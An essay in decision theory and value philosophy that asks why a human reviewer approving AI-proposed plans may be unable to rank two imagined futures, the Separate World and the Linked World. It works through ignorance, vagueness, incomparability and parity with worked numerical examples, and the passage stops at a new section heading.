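# Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity: why a human reviewer may be unable to rank the futures an AI proposes

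## When neither of two futures seems better

People sometimes compare two options carefully and find that neither seems better, but that they do not seem equally good either. Philosophers have argued for decades about why this happens. The chooser may not know which option is better. The words used to compare the options, such as "good" and "important", may be vague. The options may be impossible to compare. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang holds, they may be comparable but related in a fourth way, called parity, which is distinct from being better, worse or equal.

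The dispute becomes practical when an AI system draws up plans and a human has to approve or reject them. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed organising powerful AI as an "open agency" instead of building a single agent that both plans and acts. In an open agency, some AI systems generate rival proposals, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with a schedule and a budget. In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, and AI systems advise them by pointing out problems and clarifying trade-offs. Here, the planner is the AI system that proposes a future, and the reviewer is the person or body that approves or rejects it.

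Drexler's examples are a factory, a communication system and a new drug. A reviewer of such plans can look at earlier factories and drugs, but a plan that changes how people live together may have no precedent and may trade one great good against another.

Suppose a planner submits two futures, both peaceful and prosperous. In the Separate World, people live long, private and independent lives. What they make and decide is recognisably their own, but many are lonely for part of their lives. In the Linked World, people share memories and feelings directly. Loneliness has nearly vanished, but few ideas or decisions belong to anyone in particular any more. The reviewer studies both descriptions, asks questions, sleeps on it, and still cannot say that either world is better. Calling them equal and tossing a coin does not seem right either.

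This has the features of what Chang (2017) calls a hard choice in *Hard Choices*: one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The two worlds are an unranked pair, a term for any two options where neither seems better and the two do not seem equally good, whatever the cause.

### Better in what respect

Chang (2013) argues in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that we can compare the value of two things only with respect to some third thing, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Similarly, we can compare two sticks only with respect to something such as length or mass, and one may be longer but have less mass. We may be unable to rank two careers with respect to well-being even though one is clearly better with respect to economic security. The Linked World is clearly better with respect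 to freedom from loneliness, and the Separate World is clearly better with respect to individual authorship. The reviewer has difficulty ranking them only with respect to a wider covering consideration that includes both, such as "goodness as a future for humanity".

Some philosophers, including James Griffin and Joseph Raz, think we can compare things simply in terms of "value". Chang thinks the covering consideration, the respect in which we compare them, must have more content. Her example is an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but stops after 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. A human life almost always matters more than a good meal when the two are compared directly, but the doctor is not mistaken about their value, because living a whole life well requires balancing many things. If Chang is right, we have to specify what "goodness as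 a future for humanity" includes before we can use it to compare two worlds. It might include only people's welfare, or also some continuity with how people live now. Two reviewers who specify it differently may disagree about which world is better, even if each finds the ranking easy.

Sometimes a covering consideration does not apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, because neither has a taste. Philosophers call this noncomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that they give it little attention because it does not bear on practical reasoning. It does not arise here, because both worlds are futures for humanity, and each can be good or bad as a future for humanity.

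Things can be ranked even when no common unit measures how much better one is than another. No unit measures both the pleasure of an apple pie and the worth of a lifetime's achievement, and nobody could say that the achievement adds 40 times as much to a person's well-being, but the achievement is still better. The word "incommensurable" has caused confusion on this point. It comes from Greek geometry, where it described the side and the diagonal of a square, whose lengths have no whole-number ratio. Chang keeps the word for values that lack a common unit, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. If autonomy and connection share no natural unit, a planner's single score for each world depends on a rate of exchange that somebody chose, but a reviewer might still be able to see that one world is better.

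### A missing preference and a missing value relation

Whether one world is better than the other depends on the worlds, not on which one the reviewer prefers. A tired reviewer may have no preference between two plans even though one is much better, and a reviewer who grew up in a large, close family may strongly prefer the Linked World even if it is not better. Raz's definition of incommensurability concerns only the options. As quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it counts two options as incommensurable only if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value".

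Thomas Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that economists often use "preference" to mean only what a person actually chooses, while others use it to mean what the person would choose, or a mental state that causes the choice. In the economists' sense, a reviewer who approves the Separate World prefers it, no matter how undecided they felt. We therefore cannot tell from a log of approvals which pairs the reviewer was able to rank.

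Most of the debate about value concerns trichotomy, the thesis that if two things are comparable in some respect, then either one is better in that respect or they are equally good. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) states it in terms of three relations, "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", which are supposed to cover every way two things can compare. These relations are positive because each describes how two things compare, whereas "not better than" is negative because it leaves open whether the first thing is worse, equal or something else. Chang denies that values must compare the way numbers do. Trichotomy looks obvious to anyone who pictures values as quantities, because for any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal.

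### The small improvement argument

The best-known argument about unranked pairs starts from an example of Raz's. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical one. To most people, it does not seem to. So the two original careers are not equally good.

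Chang states this generally, using A and B for the options, A+ for a slightly improved A, and V for the covering consideration.

1. Judged by V, neither of the options A and B beats the other.
2. Judged by V, A+ beats A.
3. Judged by V, A+ still does not beat B.
4. So A and B cannot be equally good in that respect.
5. So none of the three usual relations holds between them: A is not better, not worse and not equal.

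The step to line 4 needs a further principle, which Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. If A and B were equally good, B could replace A in line 2, and A+ would be better than B, which contradicts line 3.

For the reviewer, A is the Separate World, B is the Linked World, and A+ is the Separate World with a somewhat wider choice of where and how to live. A+ is better than A, but a reviewer who was torn between A and B is likely to be torn between A+ and B too.

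Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) predates the argument and uses a small bonus to test for indifference. If a person regards two acts as equivalent, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either should lead them to choose it. Savage wanted such a test because he thought it important to infer preferences from decisions rather than introspection, but he saw a weakness in the test, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He also considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, which would make room for feelings of indecision that people hesitate to call indifference. He guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", but granted that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell.

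According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce presented a version of the small-improvement argument for preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. In 1974, Ronald de Sousa described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, yet she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable. In the 1980s, Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied the reasoning to value, and Chang later gave the argument its name. Chang credits de Sousa with the first version because Savage used related premises but was not trying to establish incomparability.

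Chang's *Hard Choices* warns that bonuses of this kind, such as money or a beach holiday, may make an option more attractive in a way that has nothing to do with the original comparison. Line 2 would then be true in one respect and line 3 in another, and the argument would equivocate. The improvement therefore has to be in V. If a planner added a tax rebate to the Separate World, that would not make it a better future for humanity in the relevant sense, so the reviewer's unchanged judgment would not support the argument.

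Raleigh raises a deeper difficulty, which is that the argument assumes a form of transitivity: if A+ is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A+ is better than B. Completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory, requires that of any two options either one is better or the two are equal. It goes further than trichotomy, which applies only to things that are comparable. Someone more attached to completeness than to transitivity can accept the argument's first three lines and conclude that transitivity fails. Neither A nor B is better, so by completeness they are equally good, yet A+ is better than A and not better than B. The three judgments, transitivity and completeness cannot all be true, and the example alone does not settle which to give up. Raleigh, who mainly discusses preferences, concludes that the argument is a distraction until someone has defended transitivity on other grounds.

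That complaint is serious for preferences but has less force for value, because transitivity of this sort is close to being part of what "equally good" means. If two futures are equally good in some respect, it is hard to see how a third could be better than one of them but not the other in that respect. Denying one of the judgments is a more promising response. Donald Regan, whom Raleigh cites, holds that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three, and should say only that it is uncertain how the options compare.

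### The example in numbers

A little arithmetic shows how a small improvement can fail to settle anything. Give each world a score out of ten for autonomy and another for connection. The Separate World gets 8 and 4, the Linked World 4 and 9. Let *w* be the share of importance that goes to autonomy, so that 1 − *w* goes to connection. The totals are then:

- Separate World: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
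- Linked World: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The Separate World has the higher total when 4 + 4*w* is greater than 9 − 5*w*, that is, when *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Below 5/9 the Linked World has the higher total, and at exactly 5/9 the totals are equal.

Suppose that careful thought rules out weights below 0.4 and above 0.7 but cannot narrow the range further. The tipping point lies inside this range, so there is no verdict. If the Separate World's autonomy rises from 8 to 8.5, its total becomes 4 + 4.5*w* and the tipping point moves to 10/19, or about 0.53, which is still inside the range.

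| Weight on autonomy (*w*) | Separate (8, 4) | Improved Separate (8.5, 4) | Linked (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.60 | 5.80 | 7.00 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| 0.54 | 6.16 | 6.43 | 6.30 |
| 0.60 | 6.40 | 6.70 | 6.00 |
| 0.70 | 6.80 | 7.15 | 5.50 |

The improved Separate World beats the original at every weight in the table. But the improvement changes the winner against the Linked World only for weights between about 0.53 and 0.56, roughly a tenth of the range.

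Bigger changes can produce a verdict, depending on which score changes. Even with a perfect 10 for autonomy, the Separate World would still be behind at *w* = 0.4, with a total of 6.4 against 7. Raising its connection score from 4 to 6.5 would put it ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Connection makes more difference because the Separate World is furthest behind at *w* = 0.4, where each extra point of connection adds 0.6 to its total and each extra point of autonomy adds only 0.4.

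The scores are invented, and they make the problem look easier than it is. They make sense only if someone can put a number on autonomy in each world, and if the two goods share a scale once *w* is fixed. Many philosophers would reject one or both assumptions. The model is useful for separating four explanations that feel alike to the reviewer.

### Four explanations of the missing verdict

Perhaps one weight is correct and the reviewer does not know which. If it is 0.62, the Separate World is better, and the reviewer hesitates only because they do not know this. The small improvement argument then fails, since no single weight makes all of its premises true. If the weight is above or below 5/9, one of the original worlds is better, which contradicts the first premise. If it is exactly 5/9, the original worlds tie and the improved Separate World is better than the Linked World, which contradicts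 the third. The reviewer can truthfully report that neither world is *known* to be better, but the argument needs the stronger claim that neither is better.

The range may instead come from language. "Important", like "bald", has borderline cases, and its meaning may be too loose to determine a single weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Each admissible way of making the word precise, which philosophers call a sharpening, yields a winner or a tie. The concept doesn't determine which sharpening to use, so it is unsettled which world is better, and learning more facts about the worlds will not settle it.

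A third possibility is that the worlds have no total value. The Separate World has autonomy and the Linked World has connection, but there is no correct way, precise or rough, to add autonomy and connection together. On this view, the totals in the table don't describe anything, and the worlds are incomparable as futures for humanity, although we can still compare them in autonomy alone or in connection alone.

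On another reading, every weight in the range is permissible. Reviewers who settle on 0.45 and 0.65 then disagree about which world to prefer, and neither is making a mistake. This reading follows Wlodek Rabinowicz, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that two things are on a par when reason permits preferring either one to the other. Chang instead treats parity as a basic relation, on the same footing as "better than". In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang argues that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity, so a range of totals for each world cannot be what Chang has in mind.

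| Kind | Definition | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A ranking exists, but the reviewer lacks facts, experience or moral knowledge needed to know it. | One weight is correct, and the reviewer does not know it. |
| Vagueness | A word or concept has borderline cases, so that it is unsettled whether it applies. | "Important" fits many weights and selects none. |
| Incomparability | No positive value relation of any kind holds between the options in the respect that matters. | No weight exists, and so no total. |
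| Parity | The options are comparable, yet neither is better and they are not equally good. | Every weight in the range is permissible (Rabinowicz's model). |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same choice. A reviewer may know too little about how it feels to share memories with strangers and, even after learning more, find "important" too vague to settle the choice. Raz, who introduced the debate's standard example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, thought that both incomparability and indeterminacy of value occur. He attributed indeterminacy of value to the general indeterminacy of language.

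## Ignorance: missing facts, missing experience and missing moral knowledge

A reviewer comparing the Separate World and the Linked World may lack three kinds of knowledge. They may not know what would happen, for instance whether close friendship would survive once everybody shares memories with everybody else. They may not know what living in either world would be like, which even a complete forecast of events might leave out. Even if they knew both, they might not know how much autonomy matters compared with connection. A trial could supply the missing facts, but it is much less clear what could supply the other two kinds of knowledge.

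### What would happen

Suppose the reviewer can score each world out of 100 as a future for humanity. The Separate World scores 70. The Linked World would score 90 if close friendship survives there and 40 if it dies out, and the reviewer thinks these outcomes equally likely. The expected score of the Linked World is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities: (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 40) = 65. On these numbers, the reviewer should approve the Separate World because its score is higher.

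Now suppose the reviewer can find out about friendship before deciding. If it survives, they will approve the Linked World and get 90. If it does not, they will approve the Separate World and get 70. Each answer is equally likely, so the expected result is 80. Without the answer the best they could expect was 70, so the answer is worth 10 points, and the reviewer should wait for it if waiting costs less than that. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It depends on the odds the reviewer starts with:

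| Chance that friendship survives | Expected score of Linked | Best expected score without the answer | Expected score with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 70 (Separate) | 74 | 4 |
| 50% | 65 | 70 (Separate) | 80 | 10 |
| 60% | 70 | 70 (either) | 82 | 12 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 (Linked) | 86 | 6 |

The answer is worth most at 60%, where the two worlds have the same expected score.

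No real study would be certain to give the right answer. Suppose the reviewer starts from even odds and a trial community gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not friendship would survive. After a favourable result, the chance that friendship survives is 80%, and the Linked World's expected score is 80. After an unfavourable one, the chance is 20%, and the reviewer keeps the Separate World at 70. The average is 75, so the trial is worth 5 points, half as much as a certain answer. A trial that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise the Linked World only to 70, the same as the Separate World, and the reviewer would have no reason to switch.

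In this example the reviewer is ignorant but can still rank the options. They know the odds, so one option has the higher expected score, and adding six points to the Linked World's score, whatever happens to friendship, would reverse the ranking. The reviewer gets stuck when they cannot assign numbers to the odds or the scores.

### What it would be like to live there

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some experiences nobody can supply the scores in advance. Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Before that, she could not have known whether it would delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul calls such an experience epistemically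 transformative, because it teaches something that a person can, in practice, learn only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences.

Paul's main case is having a first child, which for most people is transformative in both ways. Suppose a couple decide by thinking about what having a child would be like for them. To choose rationally in this way, they must give each outcome at least a rough value. But they have never experienced anything similar enough to know what having a child would be like, so they cannot know its value even roughly. They might guess a value that turns out to be right, but they would have no good reason to rely on the guess. Paul concludes that choosing on this basis is not rational, whether the couple decide to have a child or to stay childless.

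People who do not know the odds can still use some decision rules. Under "maximin", they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under "maximax", the option whose best outcome is best. Paul replies that they still have to assign values to the outcomes to use either rule. A diner who doesn't know how good a restaurant is can play safe and order the steak, because they have eaten good and bad steaks before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, cannot apply either rule to Vegemite on toast. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes does not help much, because they do not know how intense either would be.

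Sharing memories directly with other people is a good candidate for an experience of this kind. The closest familiar case may be gaining a new sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes among transformative choices. It adds that many people can make this choice for someone else, since surgery can sometimes provide the missing sense. The reviewer is likewise choosing for everyone who would live in the Linked World.

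In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Antti Kauppinen objects that Paul gives experience too large a role. He argues that the value of an experience is broadly how pleasant or unpleasant it is, that people tend to overestimate how much their choices will affect this, and that other goods, such as achievement, matter much more to a life choice. If so, a reviewer can judge a good deal about the Linked World without knowing how it feels to live there. For example, they can see that few ideas there belong to anyone in particular, and count this as a loss. But the Linked World's main attraction is connection, and it is hard to judge how good a connection is without knowing anything about what it is like to have it.

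### Credences about one's own values

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers Paul by treating uncertainty about one's own values as ordinary uncertainty about the world. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know how much utility, or value, they would assign to tasting it. But they know it would be some number, so they can list the possible utilities, give each a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), and calculate expected utility as usual. They don't need to imagine the taste, because they can collect evidence about how much they would value it.

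The evidence comes mainly from other people. In Pettigrew's example, a survey of a large random sample finds that 70% of respondents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. A member of the same population who knows nothing else relevant might reasonably be 70% confident of assigning a high utility too. Suppose now that the reviewer would rate a life in the Linked World at 90 if they took to it and 40 if they didn't. If 70% of people like the reviewer had taken to it, its expected score would be (0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 40) = 75, above the Separate World's 70.

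According to Pettigrew, Paul worries that a choice made this way, based only on statistics about others, is inauthentic, like obeying a moral code whose values one does not share. Pettigrew replies that the chooser is using the statistics to learn about themselves. A chooser who learned that the people surveyed had drastically different values from their own in every other part of life would drop the 70% figure, but someone merely following the majority would keep it.

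This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and the worry is even weaker for a reviewer, because a reviewer is not mainly trying to be true to themselves.

If 70% of people would take to the Linked World and 30% would not, approving it makes most people better off and leaves a large minority badly off, which is different from gambling with one life. The average of 75 does not show this split.

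Personally transformative experiences raise a further problem because the choice may change the chooser's values. Pettigrew proposes weighting the values a person holds at each time in their life and adding up the weighted utilities. Suppose the reviewer now rates life in the Linked World at 40 but would rate it at 90 after some years there, and would rate the Separate World at 70 at both times. If *b* is the weight on the later values and 1 − *b* the weight on the present ones, the Linked World scores 40(1 − *b*) + 90*b*, or 40 + 50*b*. This is higher than the Separate World's 70 when *b* is above 0.6.

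Pettigrew does not claim to know what the weights should be. A person who gives little weight to future values unlike their current ones may turn down a good life only because they do not yet value it, but one who gives those values a lot of weight defers to judgments they do not now share. Asking which values they would prefer to have does not settle this, since that preference may change too.

*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) illustrates the difficulty by imagining that you have one chance to become a vampire, a humane one that drinks only the blood of farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all done it, and they tell you it is amazing. Their reports are good evidence that you would be glad afterwards, but weaker evidence that you should do it, because becoming a vampire may have changed what your friends care about.

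### A world nobody has lived in

Would-be parents can ask parents, and a would-be vampire can ask friends who are already vampires, but nobody has lived in the Linked World. The reviewer can still do the calculation in Pettigrew's method, listing possible utilities and assigning a credence to each, but has no survey to base the credences on. One reviewer might think there is a 20% chance that people would come to like the Linked World, another might say 80%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The Linked World's expected score is 50 at 20% and 80 at 80%. The Separate World scores 70, so the first reviewer would rank it above the Linked World and the second would rank it below.

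A reviewer who cannot narrow that range will behave as the small improvement argument describes. Raising the Separate World from 70 to 73 makes it clearly better, but 73 is still between 50 and 80, so the reviewer still cannot rank the two worlds. Yet a ranking exists in this example, and the reviewer would know it if they knew how much people would like the Linked World.

The reviewer could look for substitutes for testimony. People who have gained a sense as adults, or who have lived in very close communities, have had somewhat similar experiences, though perhaps not similar enough to help. A planner could predict what residents would report, but how far to trust these predictions depends on what a better-informed AI could know. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which volunteers shared memories for a few years. But the volunteers would probably be people who expected to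 enjoy it, and they would share memories only with a small group while everyone else lived separately. By the end they might also resemble the vampires, recommending the change partly because it had changed them. A trial would provide testimony from a few people who had partly lived in such a world, but the reviewer would still have less to go on than a couple who can ask millions of parents.

### How much the features matter

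Even if the reviewer somehow learned all of this, they would still have to decide how much importance to give autonomy. In the running example, this is the weight *w*, which careful thought narrows only to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Some philosophers, whom Chang calls epistemicists, think that one option must always be better or the two must be equal, even if it is difficult or impossible to find out which is true. The same name is used for a related view about vague words, on which "bald" has an exact boundary that nobody can know.

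In 1997, Donald Regan defended complete comparability, the view that one of the three standard relations always holds between two items. Chang calls Regan's chapter a "tenacious defense" of this view in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the same volume. Chang's later paper cites Regan as an example of an epistemicist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Regan among those who think that the relevant concepts, or language itself, leave no room for incommensurability. The two descriptions are compatible, since anyone who thinks a ranking must exist has to explain why people so often cannot find it, and ignorance is the obvious explanation.

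Paul Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, gives two arguments for the ignorance view. The first is that it posits less unexplained structure in value. We can line up many versions of the Separate World, from dreadful to superb, and compare each with the same Linked World. If a ranking always exists, the versions are worse up to some point, perhaps equal at that point, and better after it. Forrester's opponents have to explain why there is a zone in the middle where no ranking holds, or where it is unsettled. The second argument is that only the ignorance view can adequately explain which goods seem unrankable and which do not. If the zone reflects the limits of human judgment, we should expect to find it where comparisons are hard to make.

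The ignorance view can also explain why the small improvement argument is so persuasive. Suppose the reviewer thinks every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely to be the correct one. The probability that the original Separate World is better than the Linked World is then about 48%, and the small improvement in autonomy raises it to about 58%. This change is too small to put the reviewer in a position to say that the improved version is better, and they can easily conclude that it isn't better when they simply don't know whether it is.

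But the improvement does give the reviewer a reason to choose differently. Averaged over the possible weights, the original Separate World scores 6.2, the Linked World 6.25 and the improved Separate World 6.475. If the reviewer's only problem is not knowing the correct weight, and they have definite credences about it, a small improvement should sometimes decide the choice even though they still do not know which world is better. A reviewer who thinks the improvement gives them no reason to change their choice either has no definite credences about the weight or does not think there is a correct one.

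The ignorance view has its own problem. If there is always a ranking, something must make the correct weight, say, 0.6213 and not 0.6214. Forrester has to explain this exact point, whereas opponents of the view have to explain the edges of a zone. It is hard to think of any fact about autonomy and connection that could fix the weight so precisely. It is also unclear how the reviewer could discover it, since a trial community can show whether friendships last but no experiment measures how much friendship matters.

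### Desserts and kitchen lights

*Hard Choices* contains two arguments against treating ignorance as the general explanation. The first concerns matters on which people have authority about their own case. You taste some lemon sorbet and some apple pie, and judge that neither tastes better to you right now. Your judgment settles this, give or take a margin of error. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet, so by the small improvement argument the original desserts were not equally tasty either. You had tasted everything, so you were not missing any information, and Chang concludes that the difficulty lies in how the desserts are related.

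Chang anticipates the reply that the cream made too small a difference to notice, and suggests adding two dollops and an extra pinch of cinnamon, until the pie is definitely better than before. This does not fully answer the reply. Comparing a pie with a sorbet is much harder than comparing it with a slightly better pie, so the margin of error is probably wider. An improvement can be large enough to notice between two pies and still too small to notice between a pie and a sorbet. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can therefore say that you are an authority on how each dessert tastes but a less reliable judge of which is tastier. Forrester also argues that a class of supposed counterexamples to the ignorance view fails.

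Chang extends the argument to a more serious choice, between severe pain for a week and a medium-grade headache for a year. You are the authority on which hurts you more, and you might reasonably judge that neither is less painful, yet they are not equally painful. This case is less convincing than the desserts because nobody can sample a week of one pain and a year of the other side by side. The judgment depends on memory and prediction, which can both be wrong.

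The argument is of little help with the two worlds. The reviewer has not experienced the Linked World. Even if they had, they would be an authority only on how it was for them, and one person's reaction cannot settle a world's "goodness as a future for humanity". Chang's dessert example shows at most that some failures to rank a pair do not come from ignorance, which leaves open whether this is one of them.

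The second argument is that practical certainty, not knowledge, is the right standard for deciding what to do. Chang's example is wondering on your way to work whether you turned off the kitchen lights. If you left them on, they will add to your electricity bill and to global warming, but going back would make you late for a meeting. You do not know that you turned them off, but you are confident enough that going back would be irrational. This confidence is what Chang calls practical certainty. You can also be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. So the possibility of a hidden ranking does not show that you should treat the choice as a case of ignorance.

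How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. In Chang's comparison, you would need to be far more confident if you were wondering whether you had left your infant in a car with the windows rolled up than if you were wondering about the kitchen lights. Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, and claims only that people can reach it in some hard choices. In a decision about how everyone will live, the stakes are about as high as they can be.

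Your confidence about the lights also comes partly from having turned them off on hundreds of mornings and usually having been right. A reviewer has no such record of judging that neither of two unprecedented worlds is better, and no way to go home and check. Going back to check the lights may also be irrational because of the effort it takes. That is a value-of-information calculation, like the one about friendship, and it can favor stopping even when there is something to find out. A reviewer could reasonably stop investigating the two worlds because more study would take too much effort, without having any reason to think that neither is better.

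Chang does not deny that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but claims we should not assume that this ignorance makes the choice hard. The reviewer comparing the two worlds can test this only in part, by learning what they can and seeing whether they hesitate less. If a trial showed that friendship survives and the volunteers' reports were consistent, but the reviewer was still torn, the remaining difficulty would have to come from something the trial could not show: the lives of people who did not volunteer, the correct weight if there is one, or what "good" and "important" mean when people apply them to a world so unlike any they have known.

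## Vague value concepts and cases they were not made for

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can work out his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. So far she only lacks information. But if no possible inquiry could tell her whether he is obese, he is an absolute borderline case, and her doubt comes from the concept of obesity rather than her methods.

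"Autonomous" has borderline cases too. Imagine a series of societies running from the Separate World to the Linked World. In the first, nobody shares memories or feelings. In the next, everyone shares them for one minute a day, in the one after that for two, and so on up to all 1,440. Suppose that people at the start clearly make their own decisions and people at the end clearly do not. It is hard to believe that one extra minute could make the difference between being autonomous and not. But anyone who denies that it does at every step has to conclude that people linked all day are autonomous. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the same reasoning seems to show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap.

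"Friend" raises a different difficulty. Friends choose whom to confide in, but in the Linked World everyone already knows everyone's secrets. It is unclear whether confiding by choice is part of what friendship is, or only the way friends have always got to know each other. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) calls this kind of doubt criterial vagueness. For example, it may be unsettled whether generosity counts towards being "nice" at all, or whether someone must take part in communal rituals to be "religious". Such doubt is not confined to the middle of a scale. If it is unsettled whether confiding by choice matters, two residents may be borderline friends however close they are in every other way.

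The trial community described earlier was meant to show whether close friendship survives in the Linked World. The trial could measure how often residents comforted, helped and sought out each other. But if "friend" is vague in this setting, the reviewer could have a complete report and still not know whether friendship survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who accepts that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has to accept that they do not know it is seaworthy. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts that the residents are borderline cases of "friend" would need a reason to approve the Linked World other than the survival of friendship, such as that people there are rarely alone and look after each other.

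### Vague categories, comparisons and importance

Making a category precise does not always make comparisons precise. "Tall" is vague but "taller than" is not, because height has a single scale. "Balder than" is vague, because no common scale combines the number, thickness and spread of hairs. Constantinescu compares photographs of Gandhi, whose short, thin hair was spread evenly over his scalp, and Churchill, whose hair was thicker but left bare patches. Both were clearly bald, but it is unsettled who was balder.

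In another of Constantinescu's examples, Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, and Dee scores 75 on both. Suppose we stipulate that anyone who scores at least 51 on both tests is intelligent and nobody else is. "Intelligent" is now completely precise, and Cee and Dee both qualify, but we still cannot say which of them is more intelligent. We could rank them by total score, which would put Dee ahead by 150 to 149, but that would take a second stipulation. Constantinescu counts a comparison as genuinely vague only if it would stay unsettled after we had made the underlying category and the names of the things compared completely precise.

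Three things may therefore be vague for the reviewer: whether relationships in the Linked World are friendships, whether one group of people is more autonomous than another, and how important autonomy is compared with connection. Constantinescu shares John Broome's much stronger view that unranked pairs in general are cases of vagueness, but the distinction is useful even without that view.

Each kind of vagueness can affect the ranking separately. In the running example, the Linked World scores 9 for connection. Suppose it would score only 5 if relationships there did not count as friendships. Its total would then be 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − *w*, which is below the Separate World's 4 + 4*w* whenever *w* is above 0.2. The Separate World would win at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7, so the reviewer could rank the two worlds without settling how important autonomy is. If the relationships did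 count as friendships, the connection score would stay at 9 and the reviewer would be as stuck as before.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on a weight of 0.6, but "autonomous" is so vague that the Linked World's autonomy score can be anything from 3 to 5. People there control less of what they do, but perhaps they understand their own motives better, and nothing determines how to combine the two. The Linked World's total then lies between 5.4 and 6.6. The Separate World's total of 6.4 falls within that range, so the ranking is still unsettled.

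### Words that meet a new kind of case

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described how a word can fail to apply clearly even if nobody has ever had trouble using it. Suppose you find a cat next door, and it purrs when you stroke it. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? Waismann called this feature of words open texture. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

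"Mother" is a more realistic example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus, so people did not need to ask which role made her the mother. Technology now allows one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the foetus. It would be fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother, because people developed the word before the question arose.

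Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy ordinary vagueness but not open texture. We can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, but we cannot write rules for every situation nobody has thought of. The distinction is disputed. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that Waismann is wrong to see open texture as the possibility of vagueness and does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. In practice, a reviewer can find a familiar borderline in advance by looking at how people disagree now, but present usage may show no sign of a gap that only a new kind of society would expose.

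Shapiro and Roberts note that open texture often appears when something speakers took for granted stops being true. When we use "friend", we assume that people cannot look into each other's minds, so telling someone a secret is a sign of trust. When we use "autonomous", we assume that we can say whose decision something was. Even "person" may be affected. Constantinescu imagines a man called Aye who is slightly taller than Bee only if we count a mole on top of Aye's head. "Taller than" is precise here, but it is unclear what "Aye" includes. If two residents share their memories and make plans together, it may be similarly unclear where one ends and the other begins, which would make it hard to say whose autonomy the reviewer was supposed to measure.

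According to a common view, some words lack open texture because scientists can discover where their boundaries lie. Many philosophers think "gold" is such a word, since anything with the right atomic number is gold, however strange its other properties. "Friend" is a less promising candidate, because nobody expects researchers to discover a similar property that settles who counts as a friend.

When a new case turns up, people can extend the old word to it or refuse to, let the word take on two meanings, or coin new terms, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". New terms would help the reviewer describe the Linked World accurately. But if planners called its relationships "linkships", the reviewer would still have to ask whether a linkship was as valuable as a friendship.

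### Death after the ventilator

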